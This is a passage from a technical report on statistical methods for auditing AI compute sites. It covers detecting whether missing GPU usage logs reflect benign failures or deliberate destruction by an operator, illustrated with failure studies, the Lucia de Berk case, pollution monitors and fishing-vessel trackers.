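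The rules that the two sides register in advance should also include the age cutoffs, the batches and the method for merging thin bands. "New" could mean less than 30, 90 or 180 days old. With 18 losses among the reference site's new chips, chance alone moves the estimated contribution of the audited site's new chips by about six logs in either direction. An operator who could pick the highest of five independent estimates afterwards would raise the expected count by nearly seven logs on average. Real cutoffs overlap, so the actual increase would be smaller.

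## Correcting for chips that fail together

The p-value of 0.0003 assumes that the hypothetical site's 64 missing logs came from 64 independent failures. If the logs all came from eight failed servers, there may have been only eight independent failures, and the inspector should compare those eight with the number of servers expected to fail benignly. If benign failures also take out whole servers, the 40 expected missing logs correspond to five expected server failures, and an honest site would have a Poisson probability of 0.13 of losing eight or more servers.

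When chips fail together, counts of missing logs vary more than they would if every chip failed independently. This is called overdispersion. The average is still 40, but honest sites have counts far above or below it much more often.

### What makes chips fail together

The eight GPUs in a server usually share a board, power supplies and fans, and the servers in a rack share a power feed and often a cooling loop. A surge or a coolant leak can therefore make many neighboring chips fail at once. Faulty firmware can make chips fail anywhere on the site, because operators tend to install the same version on every chip of a given model.

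A firmware fault can also destroy stored records. The server vendor HPE warns customers about two defects in solid-state drives from its suppliers. One makes a drive fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, the other after 40,000. The Register (2019) quotes the company as saying that neither the drive nor its data can be recovered, and that drives put into service together will probably fail almost simultaneously. A usage log in a chip's flash memory could be vulnerable to a similar bug. Chips with the same firmware and start date would then fail together, wherever they were on the site.

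Some of the best evidence on how often failures cluster comes from Google's storage fleet. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues grouped server failures that began within two minutes of each other. They found that 37% of failures were in a burst of two or more servers, while an unrelated failure would be in one by chance only 8% of the time. Only 3% of bursts of at least ten servers had every server in a different rack. If they had assumed that servers fail independently, their estimate of how long data stored in three copies stays available would have been about 200 times too high.

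Power and cooling problems also do damage that shows up later. *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (El-Sayed and Schroeder, 2013) studied nine years of outages on ten computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the month after a power outage, a power spike, or the failure of a power supply or backup power system, a server's chance of a hardware failure was five to ten times normal. On the day after a fan failure, it was about 40 times normal. Power problems were followed by more failures of memory, boards and power supplies, but no clear increase in processor failures.

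Storage drives also fail in groups. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied nearly a million drives at Alibaba in *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* and found that correlated failures within a server or rack were common.

None of these studies measured how often a shared cause destroys logs, and most of Google's outages were temporary. An inspector who treated every shared error as a shared loss would allow for far too much grouping. On Delta's A100s, for example, Cui and colleagues found that 42% of 1,922 errors in the links between GPUs affected at least two GPUs in the same server, but staff replaced only four A100s over the same period. Delta's H100s had no link errors.

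### Racks of 72 chips

Newer machines could make the groups of chips that fail together much larger. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four. Prabhudev and Ketkar, in *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, point out that operators of such racks have to consider whole groups of linked trays instead of individual machines.

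If the hypothetical site used these racks, it would have about 278 of them. One dead rack could cause 72 missing logs, more than the 64 that looked suspicious. If all benign losses came from whole racks failing, an average of 0.56 racks would fail per audit, and at least one would fail in 43% of audits.

That is an extreme case, because one fault can make many chips unavailable without breaking them all. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) describes how Google plans for failures of its own accelerators, which it arranges in cubes of 64. One failed chip or link makes a whole cube unfit for the largest training jobs, although the other chips remain usable. Google expects at least 130 of the 144 cubes in a full system to be healthy 95% of the time. The other 14 cubes contain 896 chips, but just 14 failed chips or links, one in each cube,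 would make them all unfit for those jobs. An inspector therefore can't use availability figures like these to work out how many logs a shared failure destroys.

### Counting events instead of chips

An event is a set of losses with a single cause. The two sides need to agree in advance on how to recognize one, and a sensible rule would use both place and time. For example, losses could count as one event if the chips share a server and sent their last heartbeats within an hour of each other. If 64 losses were spread over 90 days, about 6% of them would fall within an hour of another loss by chance, but almost none of those pairs would share a server. Firmware failures need a separate rule based on version and hours of use.

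The expected number of events has to come from a reference site that uses the same rule. The figure of five dead servers is right only if benign losses at that site take out whole servers. If the site lost logs one chip at a time, eight dead servers would be extraordinary, because the chance that all eight chips in a given server independently lose their logs is 0.002⁸, or about 3 in 10²². Even one such server would show that the losses had a shared cause, though that cause could be benign.

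Real sites probably lose some logs singly and others a whole server at a time. Suppose that each kind accounts for half of benign losses, so that an honest site expects 20 single losses and 2.5 dead servers. To find the chance of 64 or more missing logs, the inspector takes each possible number of dead servers and calculates the chance of enough single losses to bring the total to at least 64. With five dead servers, for instance, 24 single losses would be enough. Weighting these chances by the probability of each number of dead servers and adding them up gives a p-value of about 0.05.

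The next table repeats this calculation for other mixtures, always with 40 missing logs expected.

| Share of benign losses that come in whole servers | Variance compared with independent losses | p-value for 64 missing logs | Alarm for a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0003 | 56 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.008 | 63 |
| 25% | 2.75 | 0.02 | 70 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.05 | 77 |
| All | 8 | 0.13 | 96 (12 servers) |

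These p-values use only the total number of missing logs. An inspector who knows which servers the logs came from can do better by testing single losses and dead servers separately. Suppose the site with the half-and-half mixture has 40 single losses and three dead servers. Three dead servers is close to the expected 2.5, but 40 single losses, when 20 are expected, has a p-value of 0.00005. Even after doubling to account for two tests, that is far stronger evidence than the 0.05 from the total. If the same 64 logs came from 24 single losses and five dead servers, the p-values would be 0.21 and 0.11, neither of which is unusual.

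### How much grouping widens the count

Sorting losses into events isn't always possible, since a shared cause may kill some chips in a group and spare others. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people in the same household, and they correct for it with a multiplier called the design effect. For *N* chips in groups of *g*, each with a chance *q* of losing its log, the variance of the count is

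*Nq*(1 − *q*) × [1 + (*g* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the losses of two chips in the same group. Each chip contributes *q*(1 − *q*) to the variance by itself, and another *ρq*(1 − *q*) for each of the other *g* − 1 chips in its group.

When losses are rare, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a chip loses its log when a particular neighbor has lost its log, minus the chip's usual chance. In the half-and-half mixture, a missing log has an even chance of coming from a dead server, so *ρ* is about 0.5 and the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. In a group of 72, a correlation of 0.05 would give about the same multiplier.

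A large increase in risk can mean a small correlation. At Los Alamos, a server's chance of failing within a week rose from 2.04% to 4.6% after another server in its rack failed. If one missing log raised the chance that a neighboring chip's log was missing in the same proportion, from 0.2% to 0.45%, *ρ* would be 0.0025. That would increase the variance by less than 2% for servers of eight chips and by 18% for racks of 72. The correction is large mainly when one event destroys a large share of the logs in a group.

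Grouping also matters less at large sites, while the effect of uncertainty about the benign rate doesn't shrink with size. At a site with 200,000 chips and the half-and-half mixture, we would expect 400 missing logs, with a standard deviation of 42. A 60% excess would be more than five standard deviations above that. The same excess had a p-value of 0.04 when the rate was instead uncertain by 30%.

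### Choosing a model

The design effect gives the variance but not the chance of each count. The beta-binomial distribution gives both for groups of a fixed size. It assumes that each server has its own chance of losing logs, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. The chance that exactly *k* of a server's *g* chips lose their logs is

C(*g*, *k*) × B(*k* + *α*, *g* − *k* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

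where B is the beta function, *α* = *q*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ* and *β* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*.

At the hypothetical site, a *ρ* of 0.5 would give about five servers with one missing log, 2.5 with two, and 0.6 with all eight. That pattern would fit overheating, which might destroy two chips in a server and leave the rest working. The mixture of single losses and dead servers fits all-or-nothing events, such as a surge that burns out a whole board. Both models give a p-value of about 0.05 for the total, so the choice between them matters mainly when the inspector also tests the pattern of losses.

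The negative binomial distribution, already used for an uncertain benign rate, also works when the groups have no fixed size or when conditions change over time. For example, if hot weeks raise the risk to every chip, weekly counts of missing logs may follow this distribution. When groups have no clear boundaries, a model can base the correlation between chips on the distance between them, as in the Titan model of Clark and colleagues.

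Quasi-Poisson is the simplest correction. It multiplies the Poisson variance by a factor *φ* estimated from data and makes no assumption about the rest of the distribution. With *φ* = 4.5, the excess of 24 logs is 24/√(4.5 × 40) = 1.8 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. The mixture gave 0.05, so quasi-Poisson, like other normal approximations, slightly overstates the evidence here. It is useful as a quick check, or when the reference site has published only totals.

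The choice between a Poisson and an overdispersed model can change a conclusion. El-Sayed and Schroeder fitted both a Poisson and a negative binomial model to the outages on one cluster. The effect of a server's maximum temperature was statistically significant in the Poisson model (p = 0.04) but not in the negative binomial model (p = 0.28), so it could easily be due to chance.

Unreliable servers are another source of overdispersion. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating failures in AI clusters, separates random failures from systematic ones, most of which come from a small share of servers. If missing logs at the hypothetical site were as concentrated as the failures that Ma and colleagues studied, *ρ* would be about 0.015 and the variance would rise by only a tenth.

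### Measuring the grouping at a reference site

Suppose that the reference site has 30,000 chips in servers of eight, and that its 60 missing logs consist of 28 single losses and all 32 logs from four dead servers. To test for grouping, the inspector can count the pairs of missing logs that share a server. This adapts a score that Ford and colleagues used for bursts of failures, which counts the pairs of failed servers that share a rack. Each dead server has 28 pairs of missing logs, so the site has 112. If the 60 losses were scattered at random, the expected number would be 0.4.

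In less obvious cases, a computer can assign the missing logs to random chips thousands of times and record how often it gets at least as many pairs. The number of pairs also gives an estimate of *ρ*:

*ρ* ≈ 2 × pairs / (missing logs × (*g* − 1)) = 224/420 = 0.53

This makes the design effect about 4.7.

If the inspector has only totals for different parts of the site, a chi-squared test can detect overdispersion. The inspector divides the site into equal blocks, sums (count − mean)²/mean over the blocks, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are blocks. Suppose the reference site has 30 blocks of 1,000 chips. The four blocks with a dead server have nine missing logs each, 24 blocks have one each, and two have none. The sum is 114, whereas independent losses would give about 29. Dividing 114 by 29 gives a quasi-Poisson factor *φ*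 of 3.9. The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when blocks average far fewer than two losses, so random reassignment is safer in that case.

These estimates are rough because they depend on only four dead servers. The 95% interval for a count of four runs from about 1 to 10, so *ρ* could range from about 0.24 to 0.74. Grouping also increases the uncertainty in the benign rate, from 13% for sixty independent losses to about 28% with a design effect of 4.7. Allowing for that uncertainty as well raises the p-value for the audited site's 64 missing logs from 0.05 to roughly 0.09.

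Rare, large events are harder to measure. If a site loses a whole rack once every five years, only about 5% of 90-day periods will include such a loss. A reference site that passes a test for overdispersion could still lose a rack in the next audit, so the inspector needs long records from many sites.

As with the benign rate, the inspector shouldn't estimate the grouping from the audited site, because an operator who wrecked whole servers would raise the measured correlation.

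### The trial of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch murder trial shows how badly a calculation can go wrong when it ignores this kind of variation. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022) recounts the case of Lucia de Berk, a pediatric nurse. At her original trial, an expert put the probability that so many deaths would happen during her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. The court convicted her in 2003 of four murders and three attempted murders, and the murder convictions rose to seven after an appeal in 2004. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010, after other experts had questioned both the statistics and the medical evidence.

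*Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) recalculates the probability from the expert's data. The wards had 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, 14 of them during de Berk's 201 shifts. At the average rate, 201 shifts would have 3.1 incidents.

| Method | Probability of at least 14 incidents |
|---|---|
| The expert's product of three p-values | 1 in 342 million |
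| Data combined, every nurse with the same rate | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Data combined, rates that vary between nurses | 1 in 49 |

The expert calculated a p-value for each of three wards and multiplied them. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) calls this an elementary error, because the product of several p-values isn't a p-value. Multiplying three unremarkable p-values of 0.5 would give 0.125, and multiplying twenty would give about one in a million. A nurse who worked on more wards would look guiltier for that reason alone. An inspector who multiplied the p-values from separate halls of a data center would make the same mistake.

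The difference between 1 in 3.8 million and 1 in 49 comes from dropping the assumption that all nurses have the same incident rate. Some nurses work more nights or call a doctor sooner, and one patient can cause several incidents. Gill and colleagues gave each nurse a rate drawn from an exponential distribution, with a Poisson number of incidents at that rate. The chance of *k* or more incidents when a nurse expects *m* is then

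(*m*/(1 + *m*))^*k* = (3.13/4.13)¹⁴ = 0.021

This variation is substantial, though Gill and colleagues call it modest. The standard deviation of the rate equals its mean, and in two-thirds of pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. They assumed this distribution rather than measuring it. With a gamma distribution half as wide, the probability would be about 1 in 720. Both figures are far less damning than the one the expert gave the court, but they differ enough that an inspector should measure the variation at honest sites instead of picking a convenient model.

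### Can an operator hide behind the correction?

Correcting for grouping lets a dishonest operator remove more logs without triggering the alarm. With the half-and-half mixture, the alarm threshold rises from 56 missing logs to 77. Counting events also encourages an operator to destroy whole servers, since destroying a server removes eight logs but counts as one event.

The room to hide chips is limited, at least for a large training run. Shavit's example of a run on 314 chips would fill 40 servers, and 40 extra dead servers would be obvious where five are expected. The run would also fit in five racks of 72 chips, but five dead racks would still give a p-value of 0.0003 if 0.56 were expected. However, a single staged rack failure would pass the test, so the inspector has to check large failures individually.

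A real event should leave evidence beyond the missing logs. Heartbeats from all the affected chips should stop at about the same time, and network equipment should record their links going down. Power meters should show a surge or an outage. Other hardware should need repairs too. At Los Alamos, about a quarter of the servers affected by a power outage or spike needed unscheduled hardware maintenance within a month, nearly 90 times the normal rate. The inspector should be suspicious if a supposed surge destroyed eight accelerators but left every fan, power supply and memory module nearby unharmed.

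Repair records are useful but often late or incomplete. Wang, Zhang and Xu, in *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?*, studied 290,000 repair tickets, which recorded details such as the time, location and type of each failure. Operators took 42 days on average to respond to failures they meant to fix, and more than 140 days for a tenth of tickets. A genuine failure might therefore be repaired only after a 90-day audit had ended.

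Even honest operators can't always explain a large event, so an inspector who treated every unexplained event as sabotage would accuse some of them. In November 2015, more than 5,000 servers in the same study reported hard-drive failures, nearly all within six hours on one night. Staff replaced or retired the drives, but Wang, Zhang and Xu still didn't know the cause.

A sound rule would be to count a group of losses as one event only if records outside the operator's control, such as heartbeats on the trusted server or the electricity supplier's data, support it. For an unconfirmed event, the inspector can calculate the p-value twice, once counting the losses as one event and once counting each missing log separately. If the site passes only when they count as one event, the damaged chips should go to a laboratory. Chips from confirmed events may also need laboratory examination, because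 an operator could cause a surge on purpose and the power records would show the surge but not who caused it.

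## Testing whether losses concentrate on chips active in one period

The tests of total losses depend on a rate of benign loss taken from outside the audited site, and that rate is often very uncertain. An inspector can avoid much of this problem by comparing chips within the site. Suppose an intelligence report points to a forbidden training run during one part of the audit period, called the activity window. An operator who wanted to hide the run would destroy the logs of the chips that took part. Ordinary failures don't depend on what a log contains. A power surge that burns out a board, for example, destroys its logs whether or not they are incriminating. Benign losses should therefore fall on chips that were active in the window and chips that weren't in proportion to the number of chips in each group and how long each chip was exposed to failure.

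### Fisher's exact test

At the hypothetical site, 5,000 of the 20,000 chips were active in the window. That is a quarter, so about 16 of the 64 missing logs should belong to them. Suppose the inspector finds that 48 do.

| | Log missing | Log not missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the window | 48 | 4,952 | 5,000 |
| Not active | 16 | 14,984 | 15,000 |
| Total | 64 | 19,936 | 20,000 |

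Fisher's exact test treats the totals in the margins as fixed. If chance alone had scattered 64 missing logs over 20,000 chips, the probability that exactly *k* landed on active chips would be

C(5,000, *k*) × C(15,000, 64 − *k*) / C(20,000, 64)

This is the hypergeometric distribution again, with active chips in place of sampled ones. Adding up the terms from 48 to 64 gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

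The benign rate cancels out of the formula as long as it is the same for both groups. If the site's true rate were 0.32% instead of 0.2%, the expected total would be 64 missing logs and the observed total would look normal, but only 16 of them should still be on active chips.

This makes the comparison much more sensitive than the total when the benign rate is uncertain. Suppose the site has exactly 40 benign losses, 10 of them on active chips. If the operator destroys 11 more logs, all from active chips, then active chips account for 21 of the 51 losses and the p-value is 0.008. With 30% uncertainty in the benign rate, the total wouldn't reach its alarm threshold of 78 until the operator had destroyed 38 logs.

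But these p-values assume that chips fail independently. Suppose the 64 missing logs came from eight dead servers, six of them active, and the active chips filled 625 of the 2,500 servers. The test then has only eight losses, and we would expect two of them to be on active servers by chance. The p-value is about 0.004, which is still fairly strong evidence but much weaker than 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The active servers' loss rate is nine times that of the others, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to about 90.

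### Choosing which chips to compare

The comparison should cover only chips still working when the window opened, and only losses after that date. A chip that died earlier can't have been active in the window, so including such chips puts all the early losses in the inactive group and makes the active group look too safe. If the window opened on day 45 of a 90-day audit and a quarter of the chips were active in it, an honest site with 40 evenly spaced losses would have 20 after that day, about five of them on active chips. An inspector who used all 40 losses would expect ten on active chips, so the operator could destroy five active chips' logs without creating an apparent excess. In the running example, the window opened at the start of the audit, so all 64 losses count.

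The test also needs enough inactive chips. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilization of 83% and 85% on Meta's two research clusters. If 83% of the hypothetical site's servers were active, all eight dead servers would be active by chance 22% of the time.

At a busy site, it is better to group chips by job. The table suggests this, because 4,952 of the 5,000 active chips have no missing logs. One surviving log can expose a run, so destroying 48 logs could hide only a small job that ran alongside other work, not a run on all the active chips. If six of the eight dead servers had worked on the same ten-server job, the p-value for that job would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, even if every other server on the site had also been busy.

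### Allowing for age and location

Active and inactive chips may differ in ways that affect their failure rates. If the operator ran the job mostly on new chips, burn-in failures would concentrate among the active chips even without wrongdoing. The Mantel-Haenszel test accounts for this by comparing active and inactive chips only within the same stratum, such as an age band or a row of racks, and combining the results.

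Suppose that 500 of the hypothetical site's servers are new, and that most of the active servers are among them.

| Age band | Servers | Active | Dead | Dead and active | Expected dead and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 500 | 375 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Older | 2,000 | 250 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2,500 | 625 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |

In each band, the expected number is the number of dead servers times the share that were active. The bands together predict 3.5 active dead servers, up from two, because new servers died more often and were more often active. The test statistic is

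*z* = Σ(observed − expected) / √Σ*V*

where a band with *S* servers, *D* of them dead, and a share *a* of them active has the variance

*V* = *D* × *a*(1 − *a*) × (*S* − *D*)/(*S* − 1)

Here *z* is 2.5/1.09 = 2.3, which gives a p-value of 0.01 under the normal approximation. That approximation is poor with so few dead servers, and an exact calculation gives 0.028. Age therefore explains part of the concentration.

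The method can't separate age from activity if the two coincide completely. If every new server had been active, the new band would have no inactive servers for comparison and would contribute nothing to the test. Dividing the site by age, rack and cooling zone at once creates many strata with the same problem, so the inspector should use only the factors that plausibly matter most.

When some losses come singly and others in whole servers, shuffling is simpler than a formula. Each shuffle keeps every server's missing logs where they are and reassigns the "active" labels at random among servers in the same stratum. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share in which at least 48 missing logs land on active servers. Suppose the 64 losses were 24 single chips and five whole servers, and the active group had 16 of the single chips and four of the servers. Without strata, the p-value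 would be about 0.0002. Only about one shuffle in 5,000 would match the result, so a good estimate would need far more than 5,000 shuffles.

### When the inspector chooses the window afterwards

The p-value of 0.004 is valid only if the inspector named the window before seeing which logs were missing. An inspector who tried twelve windows and reported the most suspicious one would have had twelve chances to find a cluster. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by twelve, which gives 0.05. If the twelve results were independent, the exact figure would be 0.049. Neither is low enough to raise an alarm at a 1% false alarm rate.

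Bonferroni is too strict when windows overlap, because neighboring windows contain many of the same active chips. A scan statistic corrects for the search more precisely. The procedure tests every candidate window and records the lowest p-value. It then randomly reassigns which servers are dead, keeping their number and every server's activity history fixed, and searches all the windows again. After thousands of repetitions, the corrected p-value is the share of reassignments whose lowest p-value was at least as low as the one from the actual data.

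The same idea applies to the dates when chips failed. An operator might destroy chips soon after learning of an audit, which would cluster the failures in time. Suppose 64 independent failures are spread at random over 90 days. A week chosen in advance has about five on average, and 12 or more only 0.35% of the time. But the busiest seven-day stretch has 12 or more about a fifth of the time. An inspector who noticed such a week and tested it as if it had been chosen in advance would mistake a fairly common pattern for a very rare one.

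Searching through jobs needs an even larger correction. Users of the larger Meta cluster submitted about 7,200 jobs a day, or roughly 650,000 in 90 days. Multiplying the ten-server job's p-value by that number gives about 10⁻⁸, so losses that concentrated would still be significant after the correction, though a much weaker concentration would not.

Registering the window in advance avoids the penalty, but revealing it could let the operator alter the activity records for those dates. The inspector can instead give the operator a hash of the dates combined with a long secret random number, then reveal both after the count. Without the random number, the operator could find the dates by hashing every possible window, since a 90-day audit has only about 4,000.

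### Finding out what a dead chip was doing

The comparison requires knowing which chips were active, including those whose logs no longer exist. The inspector therefore needs records stored somewhere else.

Scheduling software is the most direct source of information on which jobs a chip ran. The scheduler's database on Delta, the University of Illinois machine, records when each job started and ended, which nodes it used and how it finished. Cui and colleagues matched these entries with GPU errors to find which errors had made jobs fail. An inspector could use the same kind of database to match each dead chip to the jobs it ran.

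A large run can leave many separate entries. On Meta's clusters, a job can last at most seven days, so a run of several weeks appears as a series of jobs. When a server fails a health check, the scheduler restarts the job on different servers. The inspector should link these entries and count every server that worked on the run at any point, because counting only the final set would leave out the servers that failed.

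But the operator controls the scheduler and could delete a job or give it a false name, so its records need to be checked against power and network data. Operators already collect much of this data. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) studies a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs with 54 monitoring fields, including temperature, power, utilization and the traffic on each GPU's links. For records that the operator can't rewrite, Baker and colleagues propose network taps and power sensors that both sides have vetted. Versions of both could be added to existing hardware, though they still have unsolved technical problems. A power meter on a whole server can't show which of its eight chips was working, but it is precise enough for a test that counts servers.

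Random mistakes in the records weaken the test. Suppose the records correctly classify 90% of active chips and 90% of inactive ones. They would then label about 6,000 chips as active, and those chips would account for about 45 of the missing logs. The ninefold difference in loss rates would shrink to about fivefold.

Mistakes that affect dead chips differently from working ones are more dangerous because they can create a false cluster. This could happen if the inspector looked harder for signs of activity on dead chips than on working ones. A real cluster could also disappear if the sensors failed along with the chips and the inspector treated missing readings as inactivity. The inspector should apply the same records and rules to both groups, and whoever classifies the chips shouldn't know which logs are missing.

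### Could heavy load explain the cluster?

Training runs work chips hard, so active chips may fail more often. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Staff replaced GPUs more often on one of Meta's two clusters than on the other, and Kokolis and colleagues suggested that heavier workloads may be the reason. At Los Alamos, computers failed about twice as often during the busiest hours of the day as at night. But on two clusters there, the link between a node's workload and its failures was no longer significant once analysts excluded one heavily used node.

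In the ByteDance data, power draw and temperature often changed in the hours before certain faults. That doesn't settle whether heavy work damages GPUs either, because a GPU that is already failing can run hot. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* was designed to predict faults, not to measure how much damage heavy work does.

The next table shows how load could affect the evidence. It repeats the original comparison, without age bands, assuming that active chips naturally lose their logs more often.

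| Benign loss rate of active chips compared with inactive ones | p-value if chips fail separately | p-value if whole servers fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.004 |
| 2 times as high | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |
| 2.8 times as high | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 |

The last row uses the ratio between the failure rates of Meta's two clusters. Load may explain only part of that ratio, but if it explained all of it, six active servers out of eight would not be unusual.

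The best check is a comparison with an equally heavy declared run, one that the operator disclosed and whose logs the inspector has verified. Suppose another 625 servers at the site spent the same weeks on such a run, at similar power and temperature, and only one of them died. The p-value for six deaths against one is 0.06, which is evidence against the load explanation but doesn't rule it out. If five servers had died in the declared run, load would be a convincing explanation. Adding declared runs from other sites with the same chips can strengthen the comparison.

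A second check is whether the chips failed during the run. A chip that fails from overwork should fail while it is working, and in a large training job that usually leaves a record. In one incident on Delta, the system log showed a fault in a GPU's control processor, the scheduler recorded that the job on that GPU had failed, and staff then drained and rebooted the node. At the rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on 625 servers would have about 1.4 interruptions a day, so the two hours around a random moment would contain an interruption about 11% of the time. One match between a server's last heartbeat and an interruption could be luck, but matches for all six servers would be good evidence that they failed during the run. If all six stopped sending heartbeats days after the run had finished, the run's load would be a much weaker explanation.

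A third check is to count the dead chips with readable logs, which is also useful when an operator blames a high total on unreliable hardware. If load explained the 48 missing logs in the active group, about 48 other active chips should have died with readable logs. Finding only five would suggest that something had selected for destroyed logs.

### Neighboring racks and expired records

Schedulers tend to place a job's servers close together because nearby chips communicate faster. Meta's scheduler tries to do this in clusters where each rack holds two servers and ten racks form a "pod" that shares part of the network. A cooling fault in one pod could therefore damage many servers from the same run, and the missing logs would look as if someone had deliberately destroyed them.

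The inspector should first check where the dead servers were located. If all six active ones were in one pod and died together, their failures might count as a single event, leaving the period comparison almost nothing to test. If they were in six different pods, a shared local fault is much less likely. The inspector can also check idle servers in the same racks, since a coolant leak should damage them too.

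The test should move the run's whole footprint to other positions in the building and count the dead servers at each one. Shuffling individual servers would scatter a group that the scheduler had placed together. Moving the footprint works well for small runs, but a run that filled one solid quarter of the building would have only three other quarters for comparison, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.25.

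Retention limits could also make losses depend on activity. If logs had little space and overwrote their oldest entries, busy chips would fill theirs and lose early records sooner. This would affect working chips as well as dead ones, so the inspector can check working chips that were equally busy in the window. If their entries from the window survive, the retention limit can't explain why the dead chips have none.

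Lack of space isn't a very plausible excuse for missing usage logs. At Shavit's snapshot rate, a chip would record about nine hashes in 90 days. Even with 2,160 hourly heartbeats of 100 bytes each, the log would take up less than a quarter of a megabyte. Power and network data need much more space, and operators may delete them after a few weeks. The two sides should agree before the audit to keep these data until it ends, or the inspector may have no way to tell which chips were active in the first month.

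### Pollution monitors that stopped on bad days

Regulators have faced a similar problem with air pollution. In the United States, state governments run the monitors that show whether they comply with federal air quality standards. In September 2013, lane closures near the George Washington Bridge caused severe traffic jams, and a monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction.

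Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether the monitor tended to stop when its operators expected dirty air. They used public pollution alerts as a record of that expectation. Local governments issue these alerts from their own forecasts. For 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, they compared the week around each alert with days at least 11 days away from it. The monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days. That share was 10 percentage points lower in the alert weeks, and nearly 29 points lower on the day of the alert and the day before.

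Moving the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculating the difference each time gave a two-sided p-value of 0.014. An inspector who shuffles activity labels among servers is running the same test with chips in place of dates.

A test of the total number of missing samples wouldn't have caught this monitor, because only their timing was suspicious. Federal rules generally let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its required samples in each three-month period, and this one usually missed only about an eighth.

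Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 11.7% had a p-value of 0.05 or less, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and the surplus came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Flagged monitors clustered in certain metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where they made up 23 of the 86 tested. Counties that were violating federal standards, or had done so before, had the most to gain from missing data, and their monitors were 64% more likely to be flagged than others in the same state.

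The study also tested innocent explanations. Bad weather might both stop monitors and cause pollution, but several machine-learning models couldn't predict missing days from weather data. EPA officials suggested that local staff might have taken monitors offline for maintenance before the pollution arrived. Mu and colleagues didn't think this fit the data, because the maintenance would have made the monitors miss the pollution peaks.

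At the flagged monitors, estimates from neighboring monitors within 20 miles showed more high-pollution days among the missing days than among the recorded ones. The unflagged monitors had no such difference. An inspector could similarly get some idea of what a dead chip's missing logs contained by reading the surviving logs of chips that worked on the same job.

### Fishing vessels that switched off their trackers

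Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, studied gaps in the signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. Fishing crews can switch the transmitter off, but signals also disappear for technical reasons such as interference and poor satellite coverage. The researchers therefore had to remove the gaps with technical causes before looking for a pattern in the rest.

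It kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites normally received more than ten positions per vessel per day. It also required frequent signals in the 12 hours before the gap, since a transmitter that was working well is less likely to have faded out. The final rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the unintentional gaps in a set with known causes. In data from 2017 to 2019, the rule found 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid up to 6% of the vessels' time at sea.

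Welch and colleagues compared where switch-offs happened with where fishing happened, because busy fishing grounds will have more gaps of every kind. An inspector makes the same correction for exposure by counting active chips. Switch-offs were about twice as common in and around disputed national waters as the amount of fishing there would predict. They were also concentrated in areas where refrigerated cargo ships loitered, possibly to take on catches at sea.

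Some of the clusters had lawful explanations. American trawlers off Alaska probably turned off their transmitters to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, and the authorities could still follow them through a separate government system. Tuna vessels often stopped transmitting near areas with pirates. In one case, a crew turned off the ship's transmitter but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a cargo ship during the gap. Both vessels had permission for the transfer. Power and network records would help an audit in the same way that the second transmitter helped here, by showing what happened while the main record was missing.

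### Why spreading the losses is expensive

An operator who expected the period comparison might destroy extra logs elsewhere to make the losses look evenly spread. In the example, 48 missing logs on active chips would be a quarter of the total only if 192 logs were missing across the site. The operator would have to destroy another 128, all from chips whose logs it had no other reason to destroy. The total would then be nearly five times the expected 40 and far above every alarm threshold calculated so far, including the threshold of 96 for a site that loses logs only in whole servers.

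However, the operator can avoid an alarm without making the losses perfectly even. If six of eight dead servers were active, killing two more inactive servers would raise the p-value of the comparison from 0.004 to 0.02. The site would then have ten dead servers instead of the expected five, and the p-value for that total would be 0.03. Neither test would raise an alarm at a 1% false alarm rate.

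The inspector can close this gap by also testing the active group against its own expected count. That group is a quarter of the servers, so it should have a quarter of the five expected deaths, or 1.25. The chance of six or more is 0.002, or 0.004 with 30% uncertainty in the benign rate, before any allowance for running three tests. Destroying logs on inactive chips can't change this result. The test again requires a benign rate, but six deaths where 1.25 are expected is a large enough excess to remain significant even if that rate is wrong by a fair amount.

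An operator could instead keep every chip busy throughout the audit, which would not require destroying any hardware. The inspector would then have no inactive chips for comparison and would have to compare jobs instead of periods.

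## Setting the alarm threshold and handling repeated audits

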